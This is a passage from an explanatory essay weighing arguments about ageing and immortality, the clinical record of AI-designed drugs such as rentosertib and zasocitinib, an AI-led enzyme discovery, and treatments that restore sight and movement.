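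Something similar could happen with wheelchairs. If a cure for paralysis cost less than a lifetime of equipment, insurers might stop paying for the equipment, and strangers might think anyone still in a wheelchair had only themselves to blame. Shew notes that disabled people's choices already depend on what insurers will cover and what doctors will sign. She gives the example of a doctor who refuses someone a parking permit for being "too young".

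None of this would justify withholding the cure from families who want it. If most people chose it, spending on care would fall, and governments could afford to be generous to those who didn't. But governments would have to keep paying for schools, equipment and lifts that served fewer people every year, and those people would have fewer votes to defend this spending.

### Williams and the woman who was 42 for 300 years

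It is harder to imagine a sensible person refusing a treatment for ageing, because anyone who did would eventually die of old age. The British philosopher Bernard Williams nevertheless argued, in his 1973 essay *The Makropulos case*, that it is good that people are not immortal. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. By Williams's count she is 342, because an elixir has kept her at 42 for three centuries. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula despite the protests of some older men.

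Williams distinguished two sorts of desire. Someone who expects to go on living wants food, shelter and relief from pain, but these conditional desires don't give her a reason to live. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel or see her daughter grow up, does give her a reason. Makropulos has no categorical desires left, and Williams thought anybody who lived long enough would lose theirs.

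His reason was that a person's character limits what can matter to her. If her character stays the same, she will eventually have done everything that can matter to her. If it changes enough for quite different things to matter, she may escape boredom, but it is doubtful that the person enjoying the new life is still her.

### Pleasures that do not run out

The American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin reject this conclusion in *Immortality and Boredom* (2014). They repeat Fischer's earlier distinction between pleasures that exhaust themselves and pleasures that are repeatable. A man who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may feel no wish to climb it again. Repeatable pleasures, such as good meals, music, sex and prayer, can be enjoyed again and again if people leave enough time between them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking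 water for 62 years and still loved it.

Fischer argues only that a life of such pleasures could give someone a reason to carry on, not that it would contain everything worth having. People also have projects that concern more than their own experiences, and these need not run out either. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams's supporters imagine life as a large library whose books an immortal would eventually finish, when people keep writing new ones. Friendships need not run out either, since nobody gives them up after learning all there is to know about friendship.

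Their first example of an inexhaustible project, curing diseases, fits poorly here because that is the work superintelligence is supposed to take over. Their other examples, such as reading novels and making friends, would still hold.

Nobody has lived for 300 years, so both sides are extrapolating from ordinary lives. Enjoying water for 62 years is only slight evidence that a person would still enjoy it after another 6,000. Fischer has the easier task because he needs to show only that some people could avoid boredom, while Williams needs it to be inevitable for everyone. A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's view, on which a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

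The problem of identity is harder to dismiss. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin doubt that a person must keep the same deep desires to remain the same person, and ordinary lives suggest they are right. A woman of 80 seldom wants what she wanted at eight, yet she is still the same person. Even so, she might reasonably care less about someone 1,000 years from now who has her name but none of her concerns than about herself next year. If so, the later centuries in Bostrom's 2026 calculations should count for less than the earlier ones, as they do when he discounts the future.

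### A long life that can end

Williams's argument is strongest against an immortality that nobody can leave. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) describes an irreversible elixir that also rules out suicide. Someone who took it and became bored after 300 years would still have to endure eternity. Makropulos was much better off because she could stop taking her elixir.

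No medicine could make immortality inescapable. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin use the term "medical immortality" for freedom from disease and ageing, and "true immortality" for being unable to die of anything, even a direct hit from a bomb. Outside religion, they consider only medical immortality reasonable to hope for. They cite the longevity researcher Steven Austad's estimate that a medically immortal person would live 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. This implies a yearly risk of death of about 0.017%, a quarter of the 0.07% that Bostrom uses for a healthy 20-year-old.

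Gorman's bet is also less daunting when people can change their minds. Someone deciding whether to have another ten years of treatment only has to guess whether she will enjoy those years, and can decide again when they end. Choosing to stop living might still be unpleasant. If rejuvenation needed regular doses, a person who stopped taking them would start to age and might face decades of decline. If a single dose lasted for good, she would need some other way to die, which the law might not allow. She would also have to choose her own death, which most people today don't have to do.

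The risk of accidents helps answer another objection. Todd May and Martha Nussbaum argue that people take their work and relationships seriously because time is short. An immortal could always write a novel later, and friendships would matter less because there would always be time for others. But someone with medical immortality might die in a car crash next week, so she could never count on having more time. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin add that some opportunities are brief even for immortals. A father who wants to see his daughter's first steps has to be there when she takes them, even if both will live forever.

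### Bostrom's dragon

Bostrom (2002) thinks that arguments in praise of death are mostly a way of coping with it. In his *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, a huge dragon, which stands for ageing, has been eating people for centuries. Attempts to kill it have failed, so people have given up and accepted it as a fact of life. They even organise punctual deliveries of its victims. Bostrom accepts that consoling stories made sense when nothing could be done, but now that researchers can see ways to make progress, he calls such stories "fatal barriers to urgently needed action" (quoted in 33rd Square, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, 2013).

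The fable shows well how people come to accept something terrible because it has always been there. It doesn't rebut Williams's view that endless life would be bad even for someone who needed no consolation. It also makes the choice look easier than it is, because the dragon does nobody any good, whereas death from old age does at least remove people from power.

### Rulers who never leave

Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and Spaniards voted in free elections less than two years later. If he had stopped aging at 60, they might have waited much longer. Democracies would face milder versions of this problem. Judges on the United States Supreme Court may serve for life. If all nine did, and each had a 0.07% chance of dying each year, a seat would fall vacant about once every 159 years (1 ÷ (9 × 0.0007)). Company founders could keep control of their firms for centuries, and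 governments would collect very little inheritance tax.

Countries can solve some of this with ordinary laws, such as fixed terms for judges and taxes on fortunes while their owners are alive. Bostrom answers such objections by asking whether a problem is so bad that avoiding the need to solve it would justify up to 100,000 deaths a day. Slow promotion and courts that rarely get new judges are clearly not that bad.

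Dictators are the difficult case, because they are the least likely to accept a limit on their terms. Even now, a dictator's death does not always end his regime. When Kim Il Sung of North Korea died in 1994, his son took over, and his grandson followed in 2011. But rivals can at least plan for the day when an old ruler falls ill or weakens. If he never grew old, they would have to remove him while he was at full strength.

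## How AI-designed drugs have done so far

People will have to choose between a cure and a wheelchair, or live under a ruler who never grows old, only if AI helps to produce treatments that work. The most direct evidence on whether it can comes from patient trials of drugs that AI helped to create. As of December 2026, no regulator is known to have approved one as a new drug. One is in its final trial, and another has finished its main trials and is waiting for an FDA decision.

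### What "AI-designed" can mean

Software can choose a drug's target by searching genetic data and the scientific literature. It can design the molecule by generating or ranking compounds that should fit the target. Or it can only help researchers analyse their data.

News reports and social media posts often use the same label for all of these. In 2026 a cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck succeeded in a melanoma trial, and people on X hailed it as proof that AI now discovers cancer vaccines. Transformer calls that claim "a huge stretch", because machine learning was one tool among many in the vaccine's development and is routine in large biomedical projects.

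AI can also suggest a new use for an old drug. In 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI used AI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible Covid treatment, and the FDA approved that use in 2022. But chemists had designed the pill years earlier without BenevolentAI's help.

The large forecasts depend most on AI's ability to choose drug targets. A better molecule for a familiar target gives patients a better version of a treatment that somebody else might have developed anyway. For a disease like Alzheimer's, researchers still disagree about which target a drug should act on.

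### Rentosertib, for scarred lungs

The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the target for its drug rentosertib and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), half of patients die within three to four years, and the approved drugs slow the disease but don't stop it.

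Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes how the company used one program, PandaOmics, to pick a protein called TNIK as the target, and another, Chemistry42, to generate and refine molecules to block it. Human chemists then made and tested the shortlisted molecules. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, so the new idea was its link to fibrosis.

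The phase 2a trial, published in 2025, mainly tested safety. Doctors at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups for 12 weeks. Seventeen patients took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took the drug at doses of 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

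The 98.4 ml is the change from patients' own starting point. The drug's effect is the difference from placebo, about 119 ml, which is much less certain. The 95% range was 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the treated group and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group. By a rough calculation from these ranges, the difference could be anywhere from about 10 ml worse than placebo to 250 ml better. A review article, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, calls the improvement over placebo statistically significant, but the published ranges don't support this. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three treated groups, which makes it more likely that chance contributed.

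Lung capacity measurements are also noisy. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that two patients' readings changed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of treatment. In a group of 17, one false change of that size would move the average by 35 ml. But a blood marker of scarring fell most in the 60 mg group, and it fell most in patients whose lungs improved, as would be expected if the drug worked as intended.

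Seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day had a serious adverse event, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. The other two groups had two and four such patients. With groups this small, the difference could be chance, but it is a reason to watch the 60 mg dose, which looked the most effective. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. The trial will follow 320 people at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks, and its endpoint is how fast their lung capacity declines. Zuojun Xu, the doctor leading the trial, expects approval three to four years after its start if everything goes well. A smaller trial in the United States is meant to enrol 60 patients, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

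Insilico says it found the drug in 18 months, compared with a usual four and a half years, according to Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way*. Even if the 18-month figure is exact, most of the project's time has gone to other stages. The last patient finished phase 2a in August 2024 and the first entered phase 3 about two years later, so the gap between the trials was longer than the search for the molecule. The project began in 2019. If Xu is right, approval would come in 2029 or 2030, after ten or 11 years, which is about normal for a new drug.

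### Zasocitinib, for psoriasis

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, in which an overactive immune system causes itchy, scaly skin. It blocks a protein called TYK2. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns it, compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 participants. The table gives the results after 16 weeks.

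| Result at week 16 | Trial | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | 693 people | 71% | 32% | 11% |
| Clear or almost clear skin | 1,108 people | 69% | 30% | 13% |
| Completely clear skin | 693 people | 33% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Completely clear skin | 1,108 people | 25% | 4% | 1% |

The most common side effects of zasocitinib were colds, other nose and throat infections, and acne. The trials were large and found large differences, so zasocitinib is far better tested than rentosertib. The FDA has agreed to a priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. If approved, zasocitinib would be a maintenance treatment, not a cure.

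AI's share of the credit is harder to judge. People chose the target, TYK2, which was already familiar. The biotechnology company Nimbus Therapeutics began working on it with the software firm Schrödinger in 2016. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* describes the main method as physics-based simulation. The software models one molecule gradually changing into another inside the protein's pocket and calculates the energy involved. Chemists can use the result to predict which of the two would bind more tightly before they make either.

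Early in the project, the team drew up 4,000 promising molecules and used the software to choose 46 to make. Nine met the project's requirements, but this work led to a candidate other than zasocitinib, aimed at another part of TYK2. Scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb then showed that a drug could block TYK2 much more selectively by binding to a regulatory part of the protein. Nimbus changed course, screened 2.4 million compounds by computer, and chose one of the resulting families of compounds partly because it resembled a structure that Bristol Myers Squibb had published. Two years after changing course, Nimbus had the molecule that became zasocitinib.

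Much of the design was therefore computational, but the decisive biological clue came from a competitor's laboratory. Descriptions differ on whether this counts as AI. BioSpace ran the headline *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, and Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI had massively increased the number of compounds researchers could design and screen.

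The head-to-head trial of zasocitinib against Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu is the best evidence that the design work helped patients. After 16 weeks, more than 35% of people on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. Both drugs target the same protein, TYK2, so the large difference came from the better molecule.

But zasocitinib doesn't look far ahead of its rivals, although results from separate trials are hard to compare. Johnson & Johnson's Icotyde, already approved, completely cleared the skin of up to 32% of patients by week 16, and a TYK2 drug from Alumis did so for more than 40% by week 24, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026).

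### Isomorphic Labs has yet to announce a human trial

Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug company, has the strongest connection to AlphaFold. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and another $5 billion in November. It also designs drugs for Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. By August it had not tested any of its molecules in people, though it hoped to begin by the end of the year, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive results from preclinical work, which comes before any human tests, and said its first programmes were still heading towards clinical trials.

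Isomorphic says its latest software more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases of predicting how a protein and a drug molecule fit together. Nobody outside the company has replicated that result, and a chemistry result cannot show how a patient will respond. Isomorphic opened in November 2021. Five years is not slow for a company that had to build its tools first, but it is much longer than the development cycle of months or weeks that it reportedly hopes for.

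### Why phase 1 results flatter new drugs

The success rate that optimists quote most often comes from a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues. Hindustan Times reports that they found 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in early trials, compared with 40–65% for past drugs. Only 24 of the AI-discovered drugs had completed phase 1, and 21 of them succeeded. In phase 2, only four of ten succeeded, which is close to the industry's usual rate.

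Phase 1 tests only safety and dose, often in healthy volunteers, so researchers usually can't learn whether the drug treats the disease. Even a pill with no effect would pass. Software is already fairly good at predicting properties such as whether a molecule will dissolve, which may explain a high pass rate. It could also be that companies choose targets cautiously, or that a small company is reluctant to abandon its only drug.

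A higher phase 1 pass rate would still have some value. Suppose half of ordinary drugs pass phase 1 and a fifth of those are later approved, so 10% succeed overall. If AI raised the phase 1 pass rate to 85% and the later approval rate stayed the same, 17% would succeed. But this assumes the extra drugs are as likely to work as the others. If they are safe but ineffective, companies will spend more on phase 2 trials without producing more treatments.

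The phase 2 figure doesn't prove that AI makes no difference either, because with four successes among ten drugs, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

Two of the failures show that early success can be weak evidence that a drug works. In 2023 BenevolentAI tested an eczema cream whose target it had chosen with AI. Patients tolerated the cream well, but it relieved their itching and inflammation no better than a placebo. The American company Recursion used software to compare microscope images of diseased cells and found a compound that seemed to make them look healthier. In a phase 2 trial for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels, the compound met its safety goal, and scans suggested that the lesions were shrinking. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025. Rentosertib's 12-week result is about as strong as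 the evidence from those early scans.

The share of drug candidates that win approval across the industry has barely changed in decades, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Only a few companies built around AI have got a drug into late-stage testing. McKinsey estimates that investors put $8.4 billion into AI drug discovery in 2025, about twice as much as in 2023. Most of that money goes into tasks the software already does well, such as designing molecules, and much less goes into proving that a drug helps patients.

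Some companies are trying to predict the results of drug trials. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates how patients will respond to a drug, and in July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several important trials before anyone knew the results. It has been right about five of six. It correctly expected a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy to disappoint, but wrongly expected a Novartis cholesterol drug to succeed. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, so the record is promising but needs many more trials to confirm it. If such forecasts proved reliable, companies could avoid wasting years on drugs that don't work, though they would still have to find effective ones.

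### Claude and the enzyme that someone else had studied

Anthropic's September 2026 enzyme discovery is at a much earlier stage of research than any of these drugs. Its Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA sequences for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a row of short, repeating DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for one of these enzymes and an unknown protein. Anthropic said its scientists only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

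Anthropic estimates that an expert would have needed weeks or months for the same search. If all of the roughly 950 agents worked throughout, they worked about 20,000 hours in total, so the speed came largely from running many agents at once. That speed is still useful, and Amodei expects the same kind of advantage from millions of copies of an AI.

Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new way of editing genes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, replied that the results "don't demonstrate gene editing" or explain what is happening. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, found the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating. The work has not yet been peer-reviewed.

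Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The group hadn't published its findings but had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic may have trained later models on that material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists could not read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

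If Mestre's account is accurate, his group found the system first. Whether Claude found it independently matters more for judging what AI can do. Rediscovering an unpublished result would be real scientific work, but the search would prove very little if Claude had already learned the answer from Mestre's conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that no established evidence supports this suspicion, and Mestre himself raises it only as a possibility. Amodei also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a similar system. If several groups were getting close at the same time, it is easier to believe that Claude found it without help. Outsiders can't check whether it did without access to Anthropic's training data.

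### Fifty companies and no working drug

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said Vertex had let about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug. He was responding to a technology executive who had told him that AI would cure 90% of human disease within seven years. "It just doesn't work by itself," Leiden said in Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren't buying It*, though he does find AI useful as a scientist's copilot.

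If each company had an independent 6% chance of success, all 50 would fail only about one time in 20. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a success rate much above 6%, but it is consistent with a rate of 1%. The attempts weren't independent, though, since all the companies searched the same collection. Drug discovery has always involved many failures, and Leiden didn't say how many drugs 50 teams of human chemists would have found in the same data. He also didn't say when the companies tried, how long they had, or whether a "working drug" had to succeed in patients.

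We can't tell from the fifty failures whether that shared collection of data lacked the information a chemist would need or the software was too weak to find it. Optimists and sceptics differ on this question. A better system might have found the information if it was there, but without it even a superintelligence would have failed, at least until it ran new experiments.

### Old software and slow trials

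Trial results also come too late to show how well the latest AI designs drugs. Nimbus and Schrödinger started work on TYK2 in 2016 and Insilico began its project in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Rentosertib took about five years to get from first idea to the end of phase 2a. At that pace, a drug started with today's models would reach the same point in late 2031.

Even then, it would take many drugs to show an improvement. Suppose that 30% of ordinary drugs pass phase 2 and that AI raises this to 50%, which would be a major advance. Researchers would need phase 2 results from about 45 AI-designed drugs to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement, and Jayatunga and colleagues had results from ten.

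The record suggests that present tools can find good molecules quickly, at least for some targets, but that this has not yet made the rest of the process much shorter. A superintelligence could shorten it by designing the highly effective drugs that Amodei has in mind. If rentosertib had restored a litre of lung capacity instead of a tenth of a litre, the effect would have been obvious within 12 weeks in the 35 patients in the 60 mg and placebo groups. No AI-designed drug has yet had an effect on that scale. Trials of today's drugs can't show whether a better designer could find such treatments or whether damaged lungs can't recover that much.

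## How far lost sight and movement can be restored

The retina and spinal cord recover little on their own, because lost cells hardly ever grow back. Even so, several treatments have given people some sight, movement or speech over the past decade. Most are devices that bypass the damage without repairing it.

### Why the damage lasts

Photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells at the back of the eye, pass signals to bipolar cells. These pass them to ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve and run to the brain. Zebrafish can regrow dead photoreceptors, but humans can't. Nerve fibres in the human brain, optic nerve and spinal cord also barely regrow after injury. The injured cells fail to switch on many of the genes they used for growth before birth, a scar forms, and molecules in the surrounding tissue block new fibres.

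Nerves in the arm regrow at about a millimetre a day. If researchers could get fibres in the spinal cord to grow that fast, fibres cut at the neck would still need more than a year to reach the lower back, some 40 centimetres away. They would then have to connect to the right cells. After facial palsy, regrowing fibres sometimes reach the wrong muscle, and the person's eye closes whenever she smiles. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so far more of them could connect to the wrong cells.

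### Gene therapy for one inherited blindness

Luxturna, a gene therapy that American regulators approved in 2017, is the clearest example of repairing the body. It treats people with two faulty copies of the gene RPE65, a condition found in about one in 300,000 births. Their eyes lack an enzyme that recycles a chemical that photoreceptors need to detect light. They see very badly in dim light from birth and usually go blind in their twenties or thirties. A surgeon injects a harmless virus under the retina, and the virus carries a working copy of the gene into the cells there. The treatment helps only if the photoreceptors are still alive (Lorenz, 2025, *Long-term experience with gene augmentation therapy in patients with inherited retinal disease*).

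In the trials, treated patients could find their way through an obstacle course in dimmer light than before, although the sharpness of their sight hardly changed. *Genetic Therapies for Retinitis Pigmentosa* warns that practice and motivation can also improve performance on such a course. However, tests with flashes of light also suggest that patients became more sensitive to dim light. In *Real-World Safety and Effectiveness of Voretigene Neparvovec*, which follows 103 patients, the faintest flash they could detect after six months was on average 18 decibels dimmer than before treatment, or more than 60 times dimmer.

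Reports differ on whether the treatment sharpens vision. The 103 patients had no meaningful improvement on average, but *Voretigene Neparvovec Gene Therapy in Clinical Practice* (Testa, Di Iorio and colleagues, 2026) reports a median gain of 11 letters on an eye chart, about two lines, among 25 patients. Children tend to do better, probably because more of their retina survives. In one six-year-old, vision in one eye improved from about a fifth of normal sharpness to normal.

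Doctors have since found a harm that the original trials did not look for. Patches of the retina waste away in 13% to 50% of treated eyes, depending on the study, and a patch near the centre can reduce the patient's sight. The benefit has lasted at least five years on the obstacle course and seven and a half in the flash test. Nobody yet knows whether it will last a lifetime, as a cure would have to.

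Biologists developed Luxturna without modern AI. Lorenz lists no other inherited retinal disease with an approved gene replacement. AI might help biologists design similar treatments for other faulty genes, or viruses that reach more cells, but a corrected gene can't help a photoreceptor that has already died.

### PRIMA, an implant for macular degeneration

Macular degeneration destroys the centre of the retina, which people use for reading and recognising faces. In its advanced dry form, called geographic atrophy, the photoreceptors there die, but many of the bipolar cells behind them survive. The PRIMA implant, a chip two millimetres square with 378 pixels, takes over from the dead photoreceptors. A surgeon slides it under the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector in the glasses sends the picture to the chip as infrared light. Each pixel works like a tiny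 solar panel, turning the light into a pulse of current that excites the bipolar cells nearby. The signal then travels through the rest of the retina and the optic nerve to the brain.

*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports on 38 patients with an average age of 79. Of the 32 available for testing after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before, and the average gain was 25.5 letters, or about five lines. If all six missing patients had failed, the success rate would drop from 81% to 68%, which is still good for a condition with no other treatment that restores sight. At home, 27 of the 32 used the PRIMA implant to read letters, numbers or words.

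Much of the gain comes from magnification by the glasses, which can enlarge the picture up to 12 times. Without zoom, patients' average sharpness through the implant was 20/417, meaning they could read at 20 feet what a person with normal sight could read at 417. People could join the trial with natural sight of 20/320, which is slightly sharper, so all of their improvement had to come from zoom and other image processing. Ordinary magnifying aids add about 12 letters on average, according to Holz and colleagues. PRIMA seems to do better, and it enlarges only the centre of the view, leaving side vision unchanged, but no trial has compared the two directly.

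The operation puts older eyes at risk. Nineteen of the 38 patients had at least one serious adverse event, most often raised pressure in the eye. Four of the 26 events were severe, including a detached retina. Most of the 26 cleared up within two months, and natural side vision did not get worse on average.

A questionnaire about daily life found no significant improvement. Holz and colleagues point out that the trial was too small to detect one and that the questions may not suit people who see so little. David Weinberg, a retired retinal surgeon, however, writes in Science-Based Medicine's *A bionic implant to restore vision* that such a large gain on the chart should have shown up in reading and getting about. He also notes that the trial had no separate control group. Science Corporation, which owns PRIMA, designed the trial and analysed the data, so an independent trial would be valuable.

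PRIMA can now be sold in 30 European countries, as Science Corporation's *Science Corp. Announces European Commercial Launch of PRIMA* (2026) reported in July. The FDA had not yet approved it.

Patients still can't recognise faces, which is one of the things they most want. They see in shades of white, with perhaps seven levels of brightness. In *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system*, Kochnev Goldstein, Park and colleagues (2026) used a Google machine learning program to find the eyebrows, irises and lips in a picture and thicken them before sending it through a simulation of the implant. Sixteen sighted students recognised emotions better and faster with the thicker lines. Current patients could get this as a software update, though nobody has yet reported whether it helps them.

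Software can't show detail finer than the implant's pixels except by zooming in on less of the scene. Kochnev Goldstein and colleagues calculate that normal sight corresponds to pixels 4.8 micrometres wide, while PRIMA's are 100, so sight through the implant is about 21 times less sharp. Pixels of 50 micrometres would bring it to roughly 20/208, slightly worse than the 20/200 threshold for legal blindness in the United States. Pixels of 20 micrometres would give about 20/83, and a chip of the same size would need about 9,500 of them. *Enhancing prosthetic vision by upgrade of a subretinal photovoltaic implant in situ* reports that rats did well in tests with pixels nearly that small, and that surgeons could replace an old chip with a new one in rats.

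Patients also need time to learn. Only 20 of the 35 people tested at six months had gained ten letters, compared with 26 of the 32 tested at a year.

### Making other cells sensitive to light

Retinitis pigmentosa, another cause of blindness, kills photoreceptors across the whole retina. Over 1,000 mutations in more than 100 genes can cause it, so developing a separate gene therapy for each would take a very long time. Optogenetic therapy avoids this problem by using a virus to carry the gene for a light-sensitive protein into surviving bipolar or ganglion cells, so that cells that never responded to light begin to do so. The photoreceptors stay dead, so the therapy changes the body without repairing it.

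The most advanced of these treatments is MCO-010, from the American company Nanoscope Therapeutics. Its RESTORE trial compared 18 treated patients with nine who had a sham procedure, according to Retinal Physician's *Top Line Data on RESTORE Study of Optogenetic Therapy for Retinitis Pigmentosa* (2024). *Novel Therapies for Inherited Retinal Dystrophies* puts the gains after a year at about 17 letters on the high dose and 19 on the low dose, against two or three in the sham group. Unlike PRIMA's trial, this one had a control group, though a very small one.

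It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. By week 76 only the high dose still did significantly better than the sham, and by week 100 about 30% of treated patients (five or six people) had kept a meaningful gain, according to HCPLive's *RESTORE MCO-010 Significantly Improves Visual Acuity in Retinitis Pigmentosa*. In its September announcement that the FDA had accepted the drug for review, Nanoscope Therapeutics (2026) nevertheless cites a longer follow-up study to emphasise the treatment's durability.

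A similar treatment called GS030 targets the ganglion cells. Some of the nine patients in an early analysis went from seeing no light to finding and counting objects, according to *Adeno-Associated Virus Vectors in Retinal Gene Therapy*. But some healthy ganglion cells respond when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker, so if the treatment makes them all fire together, the brain receives a garbled picture. AI could plausibly help a good deal with this problem. Researchers have already used machine learning to design more sensitive light-detecting proteins, and a more capable AI might find ways to put a different protein into each type of cell.

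### Images sent straight to the brain

When the eyes or optic nerves are gone, an implant can work only through the visual cortex. A weak current there makes a blind person see a spot of light, and several spots together can suggest a shape. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues in Spain reported that a woman who had been blind for 16 years could make out simple shapes and some letters during six months with a 96-electrode implant.

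Musk's Blindsight would use many more electrodes, but its published results so far come from monkeys. According to Clubic, a Neuralink engineer said in June 2025 that one monkey responded to artificial spots of light about two-thirds of the time. At the end of October 2026, the company's list of clinical trials still included no Blindsight study. Musk compares the first version's picture to early Nintendo or Atari graphics, which implies that each electrode will produce something like a pixel.

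Research at the University of Washington in 2024 challenges that comparison, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Νέο «θαύμα» από τον Μασκ και την Neuralink* (2026). Ione Fine and Geoffrey Boynton simulated what a patient would see, based on what is known about cells in the visual cortex. Each cell responds to features such as an edge at a certain angle, over an area of the scene that differs from cell to cell, so an electrode produces a smudge rather than a neat dot. In the simulation, a film of a cat shown through 45,000 electrodes was blurred and hard to recognise. Adding electrodes won't make the picture sharp unless the software also works out what each group of cells normally signals. That is hard to learn from a blind patient, because no one can show her a picture and record how her cells respond.

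People born blind face a further obstacle because their visual cortex developed without visual input. In India, doctors have removed cataracts from children and teenagers who had been blind since birth. Many learned to use their new sight, but it usually stayed much less sharp than normal. Sight from an implant would probably be limited in the same way. Animal experiments suggest that drugs might make an adult's cortex more adaptable, but no such drug has given sight to a person born blind.

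### Electrical stimulation of the spinal cord

Doctors often call a spinal injury complete when the patient can't move or feel anything below it, but some nerve fibres usually survive. Their signals are too weak to move a muscle. Electrodes on the skin or on the surface of the cord can make the nerve cells below the injury more excitable, so that a weak signal from the brain can activate them.

The largest trial, Up-LIFT, tested a device that sends current through the skin of the neck. Chet Moritz and colleagues reported in 2024 on 60 people who had some paralysis in all four limbs. Participants did two months of rehabilitation, then two more with stimulation added. During the second period, 72% improved in both strength and hand function, including some whose injuries were decades old, and no serious adverse event was linked to the device. The trial had no sham stimulation, so some of the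 gain may have come from extra practice or hope. The FDA cleared the device that December. It needs no surgery and targets hand function, which people with tetraplegia often care about most, but it usually improves grip without restoring a normal hand.

Helping paralysed people walk has so far needed surgery. In 2022 a group in Lausanne led by Grégoire Courtine and Jocelyne Bloch reported that three men with complete paralysis took steps within a day after electrodes implanted over their lower spinal cords were switched on. Software stimulated different parts of the cord in the order walking requires. The men still needed support and months of training, and a computer set the rhythm of their steps.

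The following year the group gave Gert-Jan Oskam, who had damaged his spinal cord in a cycling accident, control of his own steps. Two implants over his motor cortex, with 64 electrodes each, detected his intention to move a leg. A machine learning program, which took only minutes to calibrate, translated it into stimulation of the cord below the injury. With the system on, he could stand, walk and climb stairs. After training, he could also walk with crutches when it was off. The device was designed to bypass the damage, but using it seems to have partly repaired it by strengthening his surviving nerve connections.

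Musk's plan for paralysed limbs is much the same, and the idea has worked in at least one person, Oskam, who has an incomplete injury. But Clubic points out that Musk has never explained how Neuralink would connect its implant to the nerves of the arms and legs.

### Stem cells

Stem cell treatments aim to repair the spinal cord itself. At Keio University in Japan, Hideyuki Okano and colleagues grew early nerve cells from adult cells that had been returned to an embryo-like state. They injected two million of these nerve cells into each of four men within weeks of a complete spinal injury. In March 2025 they announced that two of the men had improved. One could stand unaided and was learning to walk. The researchers saw no serious side effects in the first year.

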